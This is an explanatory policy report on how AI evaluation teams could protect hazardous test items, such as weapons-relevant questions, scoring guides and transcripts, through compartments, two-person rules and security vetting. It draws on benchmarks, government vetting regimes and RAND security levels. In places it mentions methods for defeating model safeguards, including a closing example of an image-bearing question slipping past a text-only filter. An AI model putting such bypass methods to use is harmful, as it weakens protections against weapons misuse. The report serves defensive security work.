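# Compartments, two-person rules and security vetting for teams that test AI for weapons-relevant abilities

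## What evaluation teams hold and the three controls proposed for it

Companies that build large AI models, and a few government bodies, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test those models for abilities that could help someone make or use a weapon. Developers run these tests under their own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting the results.

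To test whether a model can give dangerous help, an evaluation team has to write down what that help would look like. The team here means everyone who writes, runs, scores or reviews the tests, whether at a developer, a government institute or a contractor. The team therefore accumulates questions, correct answers and model outputs, some of which would be useful to people trying to build weapons.

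Weapons laboratories and intelligence services have long had a similar problem, and three of their controls have been proposed to protect evaluation teams' material: access compartments, two-person rules and security vetting. People disagree about whether these suit a field that depends on academics, contractors and publication. Some want government clearance for the most sensitive work. Others would let developers and evaluators set their own controls, with stricter ones for more dangerous items. Still others fear that secrecy will stop outsiders from checking the tests. Much of the disagreement depends on what the teams hold.

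### One biology test, from threat model to report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several kinds of test: question sets graded by software, tasks in which the model operates a computer on its own, sessions in which experts probe the model by hand ("red teaming"), and studies that compare people helped by the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Biology evaluations rely heavily on question sets. The research group Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

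A question set begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and at which step an AI system would remove an obstacle. The institute notes that detailed threat modeling often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. A government team can also draw on national-security information that a company does not have.

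Experts then write questions aimed at the obstacles. Typically they describe a failed laboratory experiment and ask what went wrong. Quality control takes several rounds. For one set in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, contributors submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols, and experts cut these to 52, with three troubleshooting questions on each.

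The answer key for multiple-choice questions is a short list of the right options. Open questions need a rubric, which states what a full answer must contain and what earns partial credit. At the UK institute, domain experts write the rubrics, a second language model marks the answers, and the team calibrates that model against scores from human experts. A rubric that software can apply has to spell out each essential component of a right answer and any acceptable alternative routes, so for a hard question it comes close to a worked expert solution. The OpenAI paper lists one set of 70 rubric-graded questions on expertise that few people have.

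Next the team runs the questions. A public chatbot may refuse them, and a refusal shows nothing about what the model knows. The UK institute therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, a model that has not learned to decline harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. Developers also frequently give the US government's testing center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the center's parent agency. The evaluators then try different wordings, tools and extra training to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They end up with transcripts of everything the model produced. They may also have a tested method for defeating its safeguards, or a retrained model that is more dangerous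 than the one they received, a possibility the institute mentions as a reason for protecting evaluators' work.

Finally, the team holds the scores and the report. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, want a report to give the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty of the score and some comparison with humans. They also ask for a sample question with the model's response, which is a problem when the questions are hazardous. They propose leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The public then gets a sanitized summary, a version of the finding from which the team has removed the hazardous detail.

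### Which objects could help an attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper to mean a risk that arises from the spread of true information. From here on, a "hazardous test item" is a question, answer key, scoring guide, threat model or model transcript that is used to test an AI system and could help someone make or use a weapon. These items vary widely in what they would reveal.

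| Object | What an attacker could gain | What it reveals about the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | A route to harm with its obstacles marked, and possibly what a government knows about likely attackers | Almost nothing |
| Questions alone | A list of problems worth solving | Nothing until someone runs them |
| Answer key with its questions | Confirmation of which choice works | Nothing |
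| Scoring guide | A near-complete expert answer | Nothing |
| Transcripts with safeguards off | Possibly expert help, mixed with errors | A great deal |
| Elicitation methods | A way to get help from a live model | A great deal |
| Scores | Which model to ask | Its strengths and weaknesses |

The middle column rests on judgement, not measurement, and the last two rows are riskier than they look. A would-be attacker can learn from a score that an approach is worth trying, even though the score contains no recipe. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where their main result was that novices who could use language models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The team, who worked mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, acknowledged that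 publishing this was an "attention hazard", a fact that directs people towards a dangerous possibility. They published it without operational detail, arguing that concealment would hide a changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

Evaluators also keep tests secret for reasons unrelated to weapons. The makers of VirBench, a test of how well AI agents retrieve virus data, explain in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) that they withhold the full set so that its answers do not leak into the text on which future models train. A model that had memorised the answers could score well without being able to retrieve the data. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with human participants, some of whom found the questions of two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks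 early. Evaluators who test unreleased models also hold the developer's commercial secrets. The reason for secrecy matters because a team can replace a leaked test but cannot take back a published method.

### An open test set and a closed one

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) dates from March 2024, and its makers intended it to be public from the start. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers' tests were private and narrow, which left other researchers little to work with. By the paper's count, academics and technical consultants wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 in biology, 2,225 in computer security and 412 in chemistry. The questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

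The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge, but avoid that knowledge itself. The reasoning is that a model that does badly on them probably lacks what a weapon-maker would need. Li and colleagues asked experts to flag anything sensitive and immediately dropped those questions. Two additional experts judged every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check the publication against US export-control rules.

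The team removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private set. Li and colleagues gave both the private and the public biology questions to two open models, before and after applying a technique that strips hazardous knowledge out of a trained model. Each time, a model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is thin evidence that teams in general could do most of their measuring with publishable material and keep only a small part private, because the two models were small by the standards of 2024 and multiple-choice knowledge is the easiest thing to approximate. Li and colleagues also caution that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Although the benchmark was made for publication, its makers still have to guard the 122 private questions.

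The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in 2025 on different terms. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists. Its 322 questions pose practical laboratory problems, often with an image. They target virology methods with dual-use potential, meaning methods that serve medicine but could also help an attacker. SecureBio says in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it left out a small portion of virology material it judged excessively hazardous. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them without images, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

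The VCT's makers filtered lightly and then restricted access, whereas Li and colleagues filtered heavily and released their set publicly. The restriction is far from total. Major laboratories share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people without biology training worked through VCT questions after agreeing not to share them. SecureBio posts scores on a public dashboard that covers nine model companies and more than three years.

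Evaluators can publish more than scores without publishing the test items. The biomedical safety benchmark *BioDisclose* (2026) uses sanitized records that keep identifiers, outcome labels and other non-sensitive data, so outsiders can redo the statistics without seeing operational detail. But outsiders cannot judge from these records whether a question was good.

### Who holds the material

Developers hold some of the most sensitive items because they have their own models without safeguards and can generate transcripts at will. They also use tests that outside firms wrote or helped to write. OpenAI made two of its biology sets with Gryphon Scientific, a contractor. SecureBio reports in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in model reports or risk frameworks. Half a dozen organisations with different security may therefore hold copies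 of a single test, and the firm that wrote it may be the smallest of them.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute designs and runs its own tests. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026, CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the center's chemical and biological team, which develops and runs tests.

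The two bodies differ in size and in how much they can disclose. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center still publishes on method, and in November 2026 it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI systems help their users ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

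### The three controls, and the people they guard against

An insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm. Some do so deliberately, and an outsider may have recruited them after they were hired or planted them beforehand. Others are careless, and paste a transcript into a shared document or take a laptop home. A control that catches planted employees may not prevent careless mistakes.

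Need-to-know is the rule, best known from the wartime atomic-bomb project, that people see only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A compartment puts this rule into practice as a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people and handling rules. Before taking its present name in February 2025, the UK institute described a very similar system in which it divides staff into groups with different access according to role, keeps a named list for each group, and assigns code names to each main AI company and each pre-deployment test. Compartments limit how much any one person can leak, but they do not stop people on the list from leaking.

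A team can arrive at the same arrangement for purely scientific reasons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who collected data from participants could not see the answers to the closed benchmarks until collection had finished. The purpose was to keep them from influencing the results, but it also meant that anyone who stole their files during collection would not have obtained the answers.

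Clearance vetting is an investigation of a person's background and conduct, repeated over time, that is used to decide whether they may handle sensitive material. The UK institute requires Developed Vetting (DV), a high level of government clearance, for its chemical and biological team. Vetting differs from an eligibility rule such as the US center's policy of employing only US citizens, because citizenship alone does not reveal a person's debts, loyalties or temper.

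The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action, so that neither can do it alone. For an evaluation team, the action might be copying a scoring guide out of secure storage or switching off a model's safeguards. Vetting takes place before a person gets access and at intervals afterwards, while the two-person rule applies when they use that access.

A team can adopt any of the three controls without the others. Suppose a government institute holds the scoring guide for a biology test. A staff member who tests models for hacking skills may have passed the strictest vetting available and still have no reason to read the guide. The university virologist who wrote half of it on a short contract needs to read all of it, but may never have had a vetting interview. The institute could let the virologist work on the file only alongside a second authorised person, without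 requiring a clearance for either of them.

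## The case for government clearance

Advocates of state vetting would not let a virologist see a test's scoring guide until investigators had checked the virologist's background. A second person in the room can stop the virologist from taking a copy, but the virologist will still have read the guide, and someone may ask about it years later. The advocates worry most about foreign intelligence services, and they argue that a company cannot investigate its own staff well enough to guard against them. They add that people with clearances can write better tests because they can use secret intelligence about who is trying to build what.

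### Recruiters with a state behind them

An intelligence service can spend years trying to recruit one employee. It can pay off the employee's debts, offer them a good job in their home country or pressure their relatives. Few employees have ever faced such tactics.

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind the television in a San Francisco conference room where the company's leaders met and briefed government officials (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). The following month, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets the engineer's wife and infant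 son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty in November (The Straits Times, *Help wanted*), and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement.

No public evidence suggests that the engineer was seeking hazardous test items, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. But if the allegations are true, the approach involved a foreign official, a job offer and a favour to the family, a pattern that clearance investigators ask about. In January, US prosecutors also won a conviction against a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, as Mint's *AI national security threat* reports.

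The espionage argument is stronger for some of an evaluation team's material than for the rest. A government that can recruit an engineer in San Francisco probably employs its own chemists and biologists, who would learn little from a virology answer key. It would gain more from an unreleased model with its safeguards off, or from a tested method for defeating those safeguards. It would gain most from a government team's threat models, which may reveal how officials learned about particular attackers. A terrorist group would have more use for the answer key but is far less able to recruit someone who has it.

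### What an employer cannot find out

US companies usually hire a screening firm to check applicants. The firm needs the applicant's permission and works mainly from court, credit and employment records. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and anti-discrimination law limits how far they can treat applicants differently because of citizenship or national origin. Companies also cannot search an intelligence agency's files to see whether an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign intelligence service.

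A state can look up an applicant's name in its intelligence records, ask allied services about them, and prosecute them if they lie on the form. Companies have tried to narrow the gap by hiring former intelligence officials. The Straits Times article reports that AI firms are recruiting former intelligence officers for counter-intelligence jobs, mostly at $200,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI put a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) on its board in 2024, and Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA on an advisory council. A retired officer knows how intelligence services recruit people and can train staff to recognise an approach, but cannot look up a name in the agency's records for a company.

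### Tests that draw on secret intelligence

Clearances would also affect the quality of the tests. At the AI Security Institute, the threat model shapes both the questions and how the team asks them. The team aims to write prompts that match the imagined attacker. If the worry is an inexperienced person, the prompts should show that person's limits, and the team might take them from recordings of real beginners using AI systems. The team also aims to put more effort into elicitation when it imagines a well-funded attacker, and it uses the threat model to decide which abilities should trigger action.

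A mistake about the attacker also distorts the test score. For example, intelligence reports might show that a group has already solved the step that everyone tests and is stuck on a later one. An uncleared team will keep testing the solved step, and its results may be falsely reassuring or alarming. A cleared team can write questions about the later step instead. Outsiders have no good way to check how often this happens, because the intelligence and the improved test would both be secret.

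Clearance makes it harder to report results to developers. The institute wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might relate to national-security risks. A cleared evaluator may discover that a model helps with a dangerous step but be unable to tell the company's uncleared engineers which one, so they have to fix the problem without knowing which step it was. Once a government team has cleared staff, the company therefore has a reason to want some too.

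### The British rule

The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an evaluator that requires government clearance, at least for one team. Its *Expression of Interest*, a standing advert for its chemical and biological team, makes appointment conditional on obtaining and keeping Developed Vetting (DV). Candidates do not need clearance when they apply, because the institute sponsors them, but they must have lived in the UK for at least 5 of the last 10 years, including one unbroken period of 12 months. An earlier advert from the institute, *Research Scientist*, warned that DV is largely restricted to UK nationals.

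Other staff face lighter checks.

| Check | Who needs it at the institute | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | All new staff | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent criminal convictions |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | Strong preference that staff be eligible | A security questionnaire, fuller criminal records and the records of the Security Service (MI5) |
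| Developed Vetting | Chemical and biological team; other roles where the advert says so | All of the above, plus finances, a long interview and referees |

The clearance condition applies to every job on the team, so an engineer who builds its testing software needs DV even if someone else writes the questions. The advert also describes close work with academia and industry, but the condition applies to appointments, so it does not specify what vetting an outside virologist needs before reading a rubric.

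### What the investigators do

DV exists mainly for people who need regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. An employer has to sponsor the application. The candidate first fills in a security questionnaire about family, partners, past addresses and foreign connections. A separate financial form covers income, savings and debts.

The government's vetting agency, United Kingdom Security Vetting, then checks criminal records, credit history and MI5's files. A vetting officer interviews the candidate, often for several hours, about upbringing, relationships, drinking, drugs, money, political views and foreign travel. The officer also speaks to referees and follows up any inconsistencies. Much of this is meant to find things that someone could use as leverage over the candidate. A debt the candidate has declared usually matters less than one they tried to hide.

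Vetting continues after clearance is granted. DV holders have to report changes such as a new partner, and they complete a yearly security appraisal with their manager. A formal review normally follows after seven years.

The nearest US equivalent is a Top Secret clearance. An agency or an approved contractor sponsors the applicant, who fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages on subjects including a decade of addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the records, interview the applicant and talk to employers, neighbours and references. An adjudicator weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, finances and past handling of protected information. Some agencies add a lie-detector test.

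The American system now relies on automated checks of criminal, credit and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. These checks have largely replaced a fresh investigation every five years. With rare and limited exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. A US rule would therefore have excluded the OpenAI engineer because of his citizenship, before any investigator had looked at his contacts, so his case is not evidence that investigations catch dangerous insiders.

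### Why nuclear test items are different

For nuclear weapons, American law already largely settles whether testers need government clearance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The Act bars access until the government has investigated the person and decided that access will not endanger the country's defence and security.

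Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but the government interprets the law to mean that Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeal court ruled on how far the doctrine reaches.

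This makes it hard to produce an ordinary question set on nuclear weapon design. A company that wants a biology test can pay virologists to write the questions and other virologists to check the answers. If it pays an uncleared physicist to write hard questions about nuclear weapon design and the physicist gets the answers right, the answer key may already be Restricted Data. A cleared physicist can't check the answers either, because Department of Energy rules stop cleared people from confirming or denying classified information that appears in public, and marking a right answer correct would be a disclosure.

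The department also issues its own clearances. A Q clearance requires the same investigation as Top Secret and allows access to the more sensitive Restricted Data, while an L clearance covers less sensitive material. Even a Q holder needs separate authorisation for certain categories of weapons data, one of which covers improvised devices.

Two developers have described how they deal with these limits. OpenAI's system card for o1, published in December 2024, says the company tested the model's nuclear and radiological knowledge with unclassified information only, and that a comprehensive assessment would require work with the Department of Energy. Anthropic left the testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, says the company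 ran no nuclear evaluations of its own. The NNSA had been testing Anthropic's models under a partnership that began in 2024. It gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

Even so, the partnership produced something that people without clearances could use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that NNSA had drawn up at a classification level low enough to share with the company's technical staff. Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests. The list was in effect a sanitized summary, and its success suggests that a developer may need fewer cleared people than the sensitivity of the subject implies. Cleared people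 at NNSA still had to decide which warning signs mattered and which they could safely release.

Federal policy on this work has since become less explicit. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that directed NNSA to develop the ability to test AI models systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, using Restricted Data where necessary. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced that memorandum in June. Its public text contains no matching instruction on such testing, although it ordered a classified annex. NNSA can still work with companies that want its help.

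### What the United States asks of everyone else

The requirements are looser for chemistry and biology. The NIST careers page for CAISSI, the US testing center, sets no vetting condition beyond the citizenship rule, even for the chemical and biological team. The center's testers may still hold clearances. None of its teams was hiring when NIST last updated the page, on 30 September 2026, and a particular job might carry extra conditions. Anyone who takes part in the classified testing that the center's agreements allow would need a clearance for that work. But the center has not published a blanket rule like the British one.

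The center also writes some of its tests with people outside government. In October 2026 it and the contractor Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses. Experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's policy chief said the company withholds the questions to keep the scores valid, and he did not present this as a way to keep them from weapon-makers.

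Hacking tests are closer to the clearance model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold. The people who run a classified process need clearances. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model, but it promises to protect models that companies hand over from insider risk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but has kept it confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sets vetting terms for company staff.

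Developers face no general clearance requirement. The June memorandum requires the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form security partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a deadline that fell in early October. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, which could let companies use some of the government's investigative resources in hiring without every employee getting a clearance, but this help is optional for both sides.

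The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds outside auditors to the people who might see hazardous test items. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They promised internal controls covering biosecurity and chemical threats, among other risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They also agreed to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. On 3 December they accepted a deadline of 31 December for hiring one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The published commitments don't require these auditors to hold a clearance. An auditor can inspect a company's procedures without opening its scoring guides, but judging the quality of a biology test requires reading at least some of it. Outside evaluators already work without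 uniform rules, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the accord does not set any.

### Who wants more

Some of the most forceful arguments for clearances concern AI development as a whole. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the most advanced laboratories would eventually need government-grade security, with researchers undergoing extreme vetting, holding clearances and working in secure facilities. His main concern was that China would steal models and research secrets. His reasoning applies to an evaluation team that holds an unreleased model, but much less to one that holds only test questions.

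Lindy Kyzer, director of content at the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, argues in an article that a secure AI programme needs cleared professionals to develop, test and monitor its systems. She cites a mandate in the Intelligence Authorization Act for a government "AI Security Playbook", which lists clearance decisions alongside insider-threat measures and the protection of model weights. The site makes its money from cleared jobs, and the article relies on an analogy with classified programmes rather than evidence from AI testing.

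In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the executive order the NSA director both sets the standard for cyber tests and decides whether a model meets it. She wants the Pentagon to bring in cleared, federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for money because their outside work is restricted. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Requiring clearance therefore need not leave a single agency to check its own work, although all the checkers would still come from the national-security world.

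After the OpenAI arrest, the advocacy group Humans First warned about foreign nationals at AI companies. Singling people out by nationality is a narrower demand than vetting. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue instead for vetting according to risk, so that American laboratories can keep hiring abroad.

Any form of government clearance also depends on the government's ability to run it. The US testing center had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Vetting also takes time, though DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) reports the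 US clearance agency's claim that AI is cutting parts of the work from months to hours.

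## The case for graded controls run by developers and evaluators

Supporters of graded controls accept that some material, above all nuclear weapon data, needs cleared staff, but they object to extending that rule to everything an evaluation team holds. A set of publishable chemistry questions carries far less risk than a scoring guide for the hardest virology problems, and a team that guards both equally will either waste effort on the questions or protect the guide too little. Under a graded scheme, the people who run the tests sort their material by hazard, tighten controls as the hazard rises, and involve the state only for the most hazardous material.

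Governments grade their own secrets in much the same way. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, describes the American system in *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation about insider threats. The grades run from material for official use only, through confidential, secret and top secret, to compartments above those, and the government spends more on protection as the consequences of a breach grow. Kelly adds that many security mistakes come from people who find the controls inconvenient and take shortcuts to get their work done. He is speaking from experience and gives no figures. If he is right, strict rules on harmless material do some damage, because staff learn to work around them and may do the same with material that matters.

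Graded controls are also quicker to start, because a team can restrict a folder today without waiting for anyone's clearance.

### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, work out a ladder of this kind in detail in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Their ladder is for algorithmic insights, not test items. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better, such as a training recipe that reaches the same performance with much less computing power. They describe what it would probably take for a company to keep a given insight from a given attacker, but do not tell companies which insights to protect.

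The team took its five classes of attacker from an earlier RAND scheme for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Each security level includes everything in the levels below it and should stop the matching class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker | What the level adds | Checks on staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary good security, without compartments | None specific to insights |
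| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments that software enforces | Background screening, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Separate encryption keys, two people for the most sensitive material | Disclosure of relationships, travel approval, exit searches |
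| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a top state behind them | Isolated sites, no one in two top compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent check |

At level 1, anyone with a working staff login can read any of the company's research insights. At level 2, sharing on a need-to-know basis becomes a habit, and managers mostly use their own judgement to decide which teams need a piece of research. The company also trains its staff in security, protects whistleblowers and closes the accounts of people who leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect many of these measures to cost little.

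The habit becomes a formal system at level 3. The company lists each compartment, its members and the files it covers. Every compartment has a codeword that gives no hint of its contents, and members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for it. Logins depend on the membership list, so removing a name ends that person's access everywhere. Software records transfers between compartments and raises an alert if, for example, someone keeps copying files from several of them into one place. Staff may not use their own devices or plug in removable drives. The UK AI Security Institute's named lists and code names resemble parts of this level.

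At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who breaks into one cannot read the others. Nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. The operating system tracks copies and extracts of a sensitive file and stops them from leaving approved locations. Each copy carries a mark unique to its recipient, and the company may also plant slightly altered versions to see which one leaks. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi. People in powerful posts must take holidays, partly so that their stand-ins can notice anything odd.

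Level 5 resembles a secret weapons laboratory. Staff work only at isolated sites and belong to a single top compartment. Couriers carry data between compartments on physical media under a two-person rule. Some employees might have to live on or next to the site.

Only this last level includes clearance. Level 3 includes background screening through commercial or government services to guard against insiders. Level 4 relies chiefly on compartments to guard against the everyday operations of a foreign intelligence agency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that an agency may succeed in planting an employee, and try to limit that employee to one compartment's secrets. They admit that planted employees are hard to detect, and regard clearance as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

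Advocates of state vetting can fairly reply that compartments help when a company can split its secrets among many people. But a biology evaluation team may have only a handful of members, all of whom need the threat model, the questions and the scoring guides, so a planted employee on that team would get nearly everything. For a small team, compartments mainly keep out the rest of the company, which strengthens the case for vetting the team's few members. The British institute's rule for its chemical and biological team fits this reasoning, since it puts the heaviest check on one small group.

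The RAND scheme also allows for outside help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably begin on levels 1 to 3 today but might need help from the national-security community with levels 4 and 5.

### What the levels rest on

The levels are based on expert opinion. Ten specialists attended RAND's two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten took part in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. RAND lists one of the 20 participants under AI research and one under AI safety. Most of the others worked in security engineering, security leadership, hardware security or the use of human spies. RAND lists none of them as specialists in biology, chemistry or model testing.

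Participants judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each security level would resist attack. The researchers compared the two sets of judgements to find levels that looked too weak or too strong, and adjusted the measures. They then asked for comments on the draft, including from people at the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. The study did not test the measures in a working company, so it does not show how many leaks a given level prevents.

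The experts agreed about the basic measures at levels 1 and 2, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders and spies. They disagreed about physical security. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing or shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against a hostile state. Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were also highly controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides accepted that strong security was expensive and that the threat was real, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

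That disagreement favours grading, since one rule for all material would force a company to settle the argument for everything it holds at once. The ratings of attacks also favour grading. Participants thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and gullible staff. These attacks work mainly because the defender made a mistake. Level 2 and level 3 measures might correct a badly configured folder, but a clearance investigation would not.

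### From training recipes to test items

Hazardous test items leak in many of the same ways as a training recipe. A company can keep model weights on a few guarded servers because they are too large a file for anyone to memorise. A training insight may be only a few sentences long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The answer to a hard laboratory question can be just as short, and it appears in the writer's notes, the scoring guide, the instructions to the language model that marks the answers, the transcripts, and the memory of everyone who worked on the question.

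AI tools can also expose restricted material. RAND's experts worried that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's files could show it to people who are not on the access list. An evaluation team has the same problem with any assistant that can search its folders. The team also has to keep its scoring guides out of the marking model's logs or store those logs in the same compartment as the guides.

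Training recipes and test materials are likely to attract different attackers. A stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it, but a scoring guide for a biology test might be most useful to a small group with very little money. RAND's levels rise with the strength of the attacker, whereas levels for test items have to rise mainly with the harm the item could do. The two scales can lead to different levels. A virology answer key may need strong protection even if the group that most wants it can manage only a level 2 attack, because a stronger thief could steal the key and sell it or pass it on, and the team could never get it back.

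According to RAND, a training insight loses its value once rivals find it for themselves or overtake it, which can happen within weeks. Knowledge of how to overcome a laboratory obstacle may stay useful to an attacker for much longer, so an evaluation team has less reason to relax its controls as a test item ages, even after it stops using the item.

### One request at three levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through their levels, from a researcher who selects training data and wants to know about another team's secret recipe. The same steps apply to an evaluation team. Suppose a company runs its virology questions against a model with the safeguards on, and the model fully answers one it should have refused. An engineer who maintains the safeguards asks to see the failed item. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the question, scoring guide and transcript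 into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the engineer saves a copy on a laptop.

At level 2, the engineer cannot open the evaluation team's files and asks a manager, who asks the head of that team. The head decides that the engineer needs to know how the safeguards failed but not the right answer, and writes a sanitized summary. It might explain that the question came with an image, that the filter checked only the text, and that most rewordings also got through. Anyone who broke into the engineer's account would find the summary but no virology information. This protection depends entirely on the team head's judgement, though, and a busy head might send the whole transcript.

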